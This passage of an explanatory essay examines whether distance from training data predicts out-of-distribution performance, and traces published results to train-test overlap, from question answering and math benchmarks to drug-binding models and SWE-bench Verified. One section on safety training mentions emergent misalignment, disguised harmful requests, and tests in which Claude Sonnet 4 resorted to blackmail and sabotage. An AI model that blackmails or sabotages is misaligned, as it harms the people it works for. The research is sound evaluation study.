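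That drop is partly a result of how the objects were selected, because the scoring models already had trouble with them. A half-hidden cup on a table could receive a low score even if the training data contains thousands of half-hidden cups. The benchmark is useful for finding weaknesses in image models, but the errors don't show that the objects were far from the training data.

Performance on even a well-chosen OOD test may poorly predict performance on other OOD tests. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained each model on one dataset and tested it on seven others at several points during training.

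Scores on different tests can rise together because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, the researchers predicted each OOD score from the model's score on its own training task, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score. For example, if a model was predicted to score 70% on one test and 60% on another but scored 75% and 55%, the differences are +5 and −5 points. The researchers then measured whether these differences rose and fell together.

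The study found no consistent pattern. Scores on the same two tests could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another. Many scores were close to chance, which adds noise and makes real correlations harder to detect. The study also covers only one kind of task.

The raw scores also show a problem for distance. The table gives accuracy for two models fine-tuned on the same dataset, MNLI, where guessing gives 50%:

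| Model | SciTail | PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 74.7% | 48.6% |
| OLMo2 32B | 53.7% | 66.9% |

SciTail was easier for OPT, while PAWS was easier for OLMo2, so any ranking of the two tests by distance from MNLI would predict the wrong order of difficulty for one of the models. The models' pretraining data also differed, so distances from all the training data might explain more. Boglioni and colleagues could not establish whether either model had seen the tests during pretraining.

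### Claims about safety training

Developers often claim that training a language model to refuse harmful requests and behave well generalizes to situations they can't list in advance. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) support such a claim by measuring the embedding similarity between each test set's prompts and the fine-tuning prompts. They trained versions of LLaMA-7B with several methods for making answers more helpful and safe. The table also gives the factuality score of the version trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

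| Test set | Similarity to fine-tuning prompts | Factuality score |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution instructions | 0.134 | 76.5% |
| OOD 1: other instructions | 0.079 | 66.2% |
| OOD 2: harder instructions | 0.150 | 85.0% |
| OOD 3: summaries of Reddit posts | 0.023 | 81.2% |

The researchers write that OOD 1 and OOD 3 are less similar to the fine-tuning data than the in-distribution test is, "as expected", but OOD 2 is more similar. They explain that OOD 2 builds harder tasks from in-distribution prompts, so the embeddings don't capture how it differs. That may be true, but it makes the check weak, because low similarity counts as evidence that a test is OOD while high similarity is treated as a limitation of the measure.

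For five of the six methods tested, the model did better on OOD 2 than on the in-distribution test and worse on OOD 1, as embedding similarity would predict. This suggests that the similarity measured for OOD 2 may be accurate, but three test sets are too few to establish a trend, and the scores depend on the quality of the reference answers. OOD 3 doesn't fit the predicted order, but its score comes from a different measure of factuality.

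Janiak and colleagues describe the similarity values as cosines between average embeddings, but two large samples of the same kind of prompt should have almost the same average, and so a cosine near 1. A value of 0.134 looks more like the average cosine between pairs of individual prompts. Either way, a few test prompts could have near-copies in the fine-tuning data without noticeably changing the similarity value.

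The more serious gap is that the similarity table omits all the test sets of harmful requests, which provide the evidence about safety. On one of these, DataAdvisor, the safety score was 1.4 points higher than on the in-distribution safety test for DPO, but 20.7 points lower for KTO, a method that learns from separate good and bad answers. Both versions started from the same model and used the same training dataset, so the distance between that dataset and DataAdvisor was the same for both and could not have predicted both results.

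*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* uses a better measurement and draws a more modest conclusion. It compares how similar evaluation prompts are to their nearest training prompts with how similar training prompts are to their own nearest neighbours. The median similarity was 0.45 for evaluation prompts and 0.50 for training prompts, on a scale where random pairs score about 0. The researchers conclude that the evaluation consists largely of new questions on topics the training data covers, and do not present it as a test of unfamiliar topics.

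Topic may also be the wrong kind of similarity to measure. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers makes it behave badly elsewhere. They combined three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). Harmful behaviour spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to those with the same topic.

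A model trained to give bad medical advice may therefore be more likely to give bad financial advice than to write a harmful summary of a medical text. An embedding model that groups texts mainly by topic would place the medical summary closer to the training data, so developers relying on it would wrongly expect the harmful summary to be the greater risk. The researchers didn't test this with embedding distances, but they found the same pattern in artificial data where they controlled both kinds of similarity.

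Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routine Compliance*, give a theoretical reason why direction can matter as well as distance. They trained models on trick questions to make them better at noticing disguised harmful requests. They call these requests OOD because the later safety training contained none. Their theory splits the change that a disguise makes to a prompt into a part that resembles variation in the training questions and a part that doesn't. Training limits the model's sensitivity to the first part but gives no guarantee about the second.

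Suppose the model's response can shift by at most 0.1 for each unit of familiar change and by at most 2 for each unit of unfamiliar change. A familiar change of length 1 can then shift the response by up to 0.1, while an unfamiliar change of length 0.5 can shift it by up to 1, ten times as much over half the distance. Wang and colleagues did not measure these quantities in their models, so the theory could explain their results but is not evidence for them.

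Training data that closely resembles a safety test isn't always the most effective. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of good behaviour in scenarios much like their tests of blackmail and sabotage, but the rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Answers with better ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3%. Training on advice to users with ethical dilemmas, which resembled the tests much less, worked as well as the best of the similar data with about one twenty-eighth as much text. When the researchers skipped the step that improved the advice, the rate was 19%, so the quality of the answers probably mattered more than their similarity to the test.

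Other training has transferred less from conversation to action. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems, after pretraining but before the rest of its training. Both kinds of document improved behaviour in chat tests by similar amounts, but neither had a detectable effect in tests where the model acted as an agent. Kutasov and colleagues' study also involved a move from chat to action, so that move alone can't explain why the results differ.

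Developers can use distance to decide which inputs people should review first if they have checked, on labelled examples from the same setting, that errors rise with distance. A large distance does not show that a test measures generalization. To find out whether a new project will cause more errors than newer code, developers would have to test the model on both.

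## Published generalization results later traced to overlap

Several well-known generalization results, including CLIP's accuracy on sketches, turned out to depend partly on training data that overlapped with the test data. Some disappeared when researchers controlled for the overlap, and others became weaker. Nobody has measured how much the overlap raised scores on the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and ZebraLogic.

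### Results that collapsed

In open-domain question answering, a model answers factual questions on any subject. By 2020, scores on the standard tests were rising quickly, and researchers used them to judge how well models recall facts. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) compared three of these tests with their own training sets and found no exact duplicate questions.

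Annotators compared each of 1,000 test questions per dataset with up to 50 training questions that had similar answers, looking for paraphrases. Depending on the dataset, between 27.5% and 33.6% of the test questions had one. In a sample of 100 paraphrase pairs, 81 differed by only a word or two, such as "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

The table gives accuracy in per cent on one of the tests, Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries.

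| Method | All questions | Duplicate question in training data | Only the answer in training data | Neither in training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder, which consults Wikipedia | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5-11B, which answers from memory | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART, which answers from memory | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Answer to the nearest training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

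BART got almost nothing right when the answer was missing from the training data, and a program that copied the answer from the most similar training question matched its overall score. Fusion-in-Decoder's score also fell when the answer was missing, but by much less.

The last column probably overstates the correction because, as Lewis and colleagues point out, few of its questions have common answers such as countries. If we remove only the duplicate questions, the published figures imply an accuracy of about 41% for Fusion-in-Decoder and 6% for BART.

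An embedding check would have caught most of the duplicates. Across the three datasets, the nearest-neighbour program in the table, which used question embeddings, retrieved a question with the right answer for 69% to 82% of the test questions that had a duplicate. The developers of the tested models supplied their models' answers for the study, and Lewis was the first author of the paper on one of those models.

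In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning raised the mathematics scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open language model, even when the rewards were random. In reinforcement learning, a model receives rewards for its answers and becomes more likely to repeat the rewarded ones. Training with random rewards did little for Llama models. The researchers suggested that the training brings out useful behaviors a model already has, such as reasoning in code.

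Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had memorized the test problems. They gave two models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often the models completed the rest word for word:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

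Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems but completed none of the problems in the two newest tests, which is strong evidence that the older tests had leaked.

To test whether the leak explained the gains, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten operations. They trained Qwen on 700 problems of each length and tested it on 300 others. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and inverted rewards, which favour wrong answers, quickly made it worse.

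The claim that random rewards improve mathematical reasoning did not hold on new problems, but memorization may not explain all of the original gain. Part of the gain came from a starting score that was too low. Qwen's base model does worse when questions are in a chat format, and training mostly raised its score back to what it was without that format.

The new problems also differ from MATH-500 in testing long calculations with many decimal places and in basing the reward on how close the answer was rather than whether it was right. A fairer comparison would use new competition problems as difficult as those in MATH-500.

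Wu and colleagues also explain how random rewards could bring out memorized answers. The training algorithm stops encouraging a change once a token's probability has moved by more than 20% of its previous value. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. The limits can therefore only restrain decreases in its probability, so on average the token becomes more likely. A token at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, both of which can be reached, so it has no such bias.

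If this explanation is right, random rewards strengthen whatever the model is already likely to write. That could be a memorized solution, but it could also be a habit of reasoning in code, as Shao and colleagues proposed.

Outsiders can't search Qwen's training data, but its developers could have used embeddings or n-grams to find standalone copies of the problems, and n-grams to find copies buried in long pages.

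### A smaller gain in compositional generalization

COGS, a 2020 benchmark, tests compositional generalization in language by leaving certain combinations of words out of the training set. In an example from a talk by Kim (2022), the training set includes "A hedgehog ate the cake" but never uses "a hedgehog" as the object of a verb. The model must then convert the test sentence "Alex saw a hedgehog" into a logical formula.

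In *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, Orhan (2021) found that pretrained models generalized better on this kind of test than models trained from scratch. The pretrained model T5 scored 83% on COGS, while models without pretraining scored between 48% and 82%.

However, Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022) argued in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models* that pretraining breaks the benchmark's control. Ordinary text contains many sentences in which somebody sees a hedgehog, so the combination isn't new to the model. They replaced the controlled words with character strings that do not occur in the pretraining data, or with newly created word embeddings. T5's accuracy fell in both cases.

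*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) repeated the test with similar results. Replacing the words drastically lowered the scores of pretrained models but not those of models trained from scratch.

That comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of prior exposure. A model trained from scratch has to learn every word, so replacing one makes little difference. A pretrained model may handle a new word badly because it has to combine it with thousands that it already knows well. Some of the drop could come from this difficulty instead of the loss of an unfair advantage.

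Orhan's results also suggest that exposure to the controlled words does not fully explain the improvement. Models pretrained only on non-English text, or only on programming languages, also did better on these English tests than models trained from scratch. These models should have seen far fewer English sentences about hedgehogs, although web text in other languages and comments in code often include some English.

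An embedding check would probably have missed the problem. The overlap that matters is the grammatical role of one word, and Michail and colleagues found that embedding models often fail to distinguish sentences in which two words swap roles. A search for "Alex saw a hedgehog" could easily rank "A hedgehog saw Alex" near the top. Parsing the pretraining text and counting how often each controlled word appears as an object would be a more direct check.

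In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues report a related effect in models that match images with text. On synthetic data, accuracy fell steadily as the test moved from combinations seen in training to unseen ones.

### Smaller gains in drug discovery

Many drugs are small molecules that work by attaching to a protein. Chemists call the small molecule a ligand and the bound pair a complex. To build models that predict how strongly the two bind, developers usually train on PDBbind, a database of about 19,000 complexes, and test on the 285 complexes of CASF2016.

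*Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction* (Graber, Stockinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that 49% of the complexes in the CASF tests had close matches in PDBbind, with a similar protein, ligand, ligand position and binding strength. The researchers removed these matches and thinned out groups of near-identical training complexes, which made the training set about 12% smaller. They call the result CleanSplit.

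The table gives the root-mean-square error on CASF2016, where lower is better. The scale is logarithmic, so an error of 1 means the predicted strength is wrong by a factor of ten.

| Method | Trained on PDBbind | Trained on CleanSplit |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five most similar training complexes | 1.517 | 1.648 |
| Pafnucy, a neural network from 2018 | 1.046 | 1.484 |
| GEMS, the researchers' own model | 1.223 | 1.308 |
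| GEMS with no information about the protein | 1.424 | 1.572 |

Pafnucy's typical error rose from a factor of about 11 to about 30, leaving it only slightly more accurate than averaging similar complexes. GenScore, the other published model that the researchers retrained, lost much less accuracy. They could not retrain most other published models, often because the developers had not released training code or data.

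The last row shows that a model could do fairly well on the original test without learning much about binding. GEMS had no information about the protein, yet it still made smaller errors than the method that averages similar complexes.

The CleanSplit filter may exaggerate these drops because it uses the correct answers to choose which training complexes to remove. In most cases, it removes a similar training complex only if its binding strength is within 1 unit of the test complex's. If a test complex has a strength of 6 and three very similar training complexes have strengths of 5.8, 6.3 and 8, the filter removes the first two and keeps the third, which misleads a model that relies on near neighbours. Graber and colleagues kept complexes like the third because these complexes show how small structural changes can greatly affect binding. Removing all three would test memorization more neutrally.

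On the 144 test complexes with no close match in the original training data, training on CleanSplit lowered GEMS's error from 1.483 to 1.367. The loss of training data is therefore unlikely to explain why GEMS had a higher error on the full test set when trained on CleanSplit.

Models that predict a ligand's position have a similar problem. AlphaFold3 and its competitors take a protein's sequence and a ligand's chemical formula and predict the three-dimensional structure of the complex. They score highly on PoseBusters, a common test. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models on 2,600 complexes released after the models' training cut-off in September 2021.

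A prediction counted as correct if it placed the ligand within 2 ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre) of its true position and got its contacts with the protein right. All four models succeeded much more often on complexes that resembled their training data. For the most novel ligand positions, the success rate was only about 20%, according to IPT Online's *Co-Folding Models*. On a similarity scale from 0 to 100, 87% of the PoseBusters complexes scored above 50, so high scores on that test are weak evidence of how well a model handles novel complexes.

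Greater physical difficulty is an unlikely explanation for the decline on novel complexes. Škrinjar and colleagues also ran a conventional physics-based docking program, and it did about equally well at every level of similarity when they gave it the correct protein shape. On familiar complexes, copying the ligand's position from the most similar training complex also came close to AlphaFold3's accuracy, at least when the researchers judged position alone.

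Training on more data of the same kind did not noticeably improve Boltz-2's accuracy on test complexes unlike its training data. It trained on over 25,000 more database entries than its predecessor, so more of the test complexes resembled its training data.

Protenix's developers, whose model was one of the four, had already listed memorization as an expected limitation. Some developers of newer models have since used the benchmark to look for the same bias.

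Results were more favourable in a study of one protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. In *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes*, AlphaFold3, Boltz-2 and Chai-1 each placed more than half of the ligands within 2 ångströms. Another version of the study, *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, reports that such models can accurately position ligands unlike those in their training data. This is good evidence that the models don't necessarily fail on unfamiliar ligands, but the results may not carry over to other proteins.

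### What general text embeddings lack

The two protein studies detected overlap with measures designed for molecules:

- Tanimoto similarity compares two molecules' lists of chemical fragments. In its simplest form, it divides the number of shared fragments by the number of different fragments in total. If two molecules have 20 and 25 fragments and share 18, the result is 18/27, or 0.67.
- The TM score compares the three-dimensional shapes of two proteins after a program has aligned them as closely as possible. A score of 1 means that the structures are identical.
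- Ligand distance measures how far apart the two ligands' atoms lie once the proteins are aligned.
- SuCOS measures how far two ligands overlap in volume and in the placement of their chemical features.

Graber and colleagues combined the first three. Besides the condition on binding strength, a training complex matched a test complex if the TM score exceeded 0.8 and

T + (1 − d) > 0.8

where T is the Tanimoto similarity and d the ligand distance. With T = 0.5 and d = 0.6, the sum is 0.9, so the pair matches. If the second ligand sits elsewhere in the protein and d is 2, the sum is −0.5 and the pair doesn't match.

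Škrinjar and colleagues multiplied SuCOS by the overlap between the two binding pockets, where the ligands attach to the proteins. If the ligands score 0.9 but the pockets only 0.3, the product is 0.27. A complex therefore counts as familiar only if both its ligand position and its pocket resemble those of a single training complex.

A similarity measure designed for the field can still miss overlap with the training data. The AlphaFold3 validation used limits of 40% on protein sequence identity and 85% on ligand fragment similarity. Škrinjar and colleagues found complexes below one of these limits that had almost the same pocket and ligand position as a training complex. Sequence identity can miss such overlap because proteins with quite different sequences can fold into the same shape.

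*Leak Proof PDBBind* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier cleaned version of PDBbind that also relies on sequences and fragments. According to an *Addendum* to the paper on the data-splitting tool DataSAIL, this version limits protein sequence identity between training and test data to 50% but allows ligand similarity of up to 0.99, so almost identical ligands can appear in both. *GRIPHIN*, a paper on a later model for predicting binding strength, reports results on this version and on CleanSplit.

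The main advantage of these measures over general text embeddings is that they give separate scores for the properties that affect binding, so researchers can specify which kind of similarity makes a test complex too familiar. The cosine between two text embeddings combines topic, wording and method in one number.

For simple word problems, researchers could build a measure closer to the protein ones by reducing each problem to its calculation, such as 7 × 12 − 9, and comparing the calculations. This would match the candle problem with the baker problem and ignore the candle shop's page. Most questions have no agreed form like this, so the nearest substitute is an LLM judge with a precise definition of a duplicate.

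Neither protein study tested a general embedding model as a filter. Such a model might catch complexes with nearly identical sequences and formulas. It would probably miss proteins that share a shape but not a sequence, unless it had learned about protein structure in training.

### Results where the effect of overlap is unknown

In each of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, a model has to fix a real problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A fix passes if it satisfies tests that the model can't see. OpenAI published the set in 2024, and it became a standard measure of programming ability.

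In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites both leaked solutions and faulty tests.

To look for leaks, the company had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some official fixes. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini wrote out the exact change and its line numbers.

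GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One requires a parameter called "edit_only", which isn't in the task description. While working on it, the model recalled that the project had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

OpenAI gives no corrected score. If GPT-5.2 reached all 31 of those solutions only through recall, and recall didn't help it elsewhere, the leak would have added 6.2 points. The real effect could be smaller, because a model might guess the name of a parameter, or larger, because recall could also help with ordinary tasks.

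Faulty tests, by contrast, lower scores because they reject correct fixes. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82). A model that failed only these flawed tasks would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so models would soon have had to pass flawed tests to improve further, and knowing the official fix is especially useful for passing those tests.

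Anthropic tried to correct for memorization when it released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It used an auditing model to estimate how likely it was that each fix had been memorized. If a task was flagged for any model, Anthropic removed it from every model's score. It concluded that contamination did not explain the new model's improvement. As with IronLLM, removing tasks does not remove any benefit from the leak on the remaining ones.

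Embedding distance would have helped little with SWE-bench Verified. Many model developers deliberately train on open-source projects, so a search would find related code for almost every task but wouldn't show which fixes the model had learned. It could also miss a single line about "edit_only" in a long list of release notes.

OpenAI found fewer and milder leaks in SWE-Bench Pro and initially recommended it as a replacement. After a later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Broken tasks can make a benchmark's scores misleading even when it has less contamination.

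Spiesberger and colleagues used embeddings to find the ten nearest training items for each ZebraLogic puzzle. They discovered that Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained copies of at least 49.5% of all the puzzles and at least 70% of those with grids of 4 × 4 or larger. The error has since been fixed. Because the copies were exact, a search for matching text should have found them too.

Olmo 3's published scores limit how much the copies are likely to have raised its performance. The model scored 18% after supervised fine-tuning, 28.4% after training on preferences between answers, and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates in the preference data, so they attribute the first increase to better reasoning. They think the copies probably caused the final 4.5-point increase.

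The reinforcement learning data also contained many problems besides the copies, and training on those could have produced some or all of that increase. To measure the effect of the copies, Olmo 3's developers would have to compare the original model with one trained on the same data without them.

### The cases compared

| Case | Outcome | Overlap and how researchers found it | Original result | Corrected result | Would an embedding check have caught it? |
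|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering from memory (BART) | Collapsed | Paraphrased questions, found by annotators | 26.5% | About 6% without duplicate questions, 0.8% without shared answers | Mostly yes |
| Random rewards for Qwen2.5 | Collapsed on new arithmetic | Test problems that the model could complete from memory | Higher MATH-500 scores | No reliable gain on new arithmetic; no corrected MATH-500 score | Probably, for standalone copies, but only with access to the data |
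| Question answering with Wikipedia (Fusion-in-Decoder) | Shrank | Paraphrased questions, found by annotators | 51.4% | About 41% without duplicate questions, 34.5% without shared answers | Mostly yes |
| Compositional generalization on COGS (T5) | Shrank | Controlled words seen in pretraining, tested by replacing them | 83% | Lower with either kind of replacement | Probably not |
| Binding strength (Pafnucy) | Shrank | Similar complexes, found with structural measures | Error of 1.046 | Error of 1.484 | Untested; probably only in part |
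| Ligand position (AlphaFold3 and similar models) | Shrank | Similar pockets and ligand positions, found with structural measures | High scores on PoseBusters | About 20% success on the most novel positions | Untested; probably only in part |
| SWE-bench Verified | Effect unknown | Official fixes that models could recall | Best score of 80.9% | None published | It would flag almost every task |
| ZebraLogic (Olmo 3) | Effect unknown | Exact copies, found by embedding search | 32.9% | None published; 28.4% before training on the copies | Yes, and it did |
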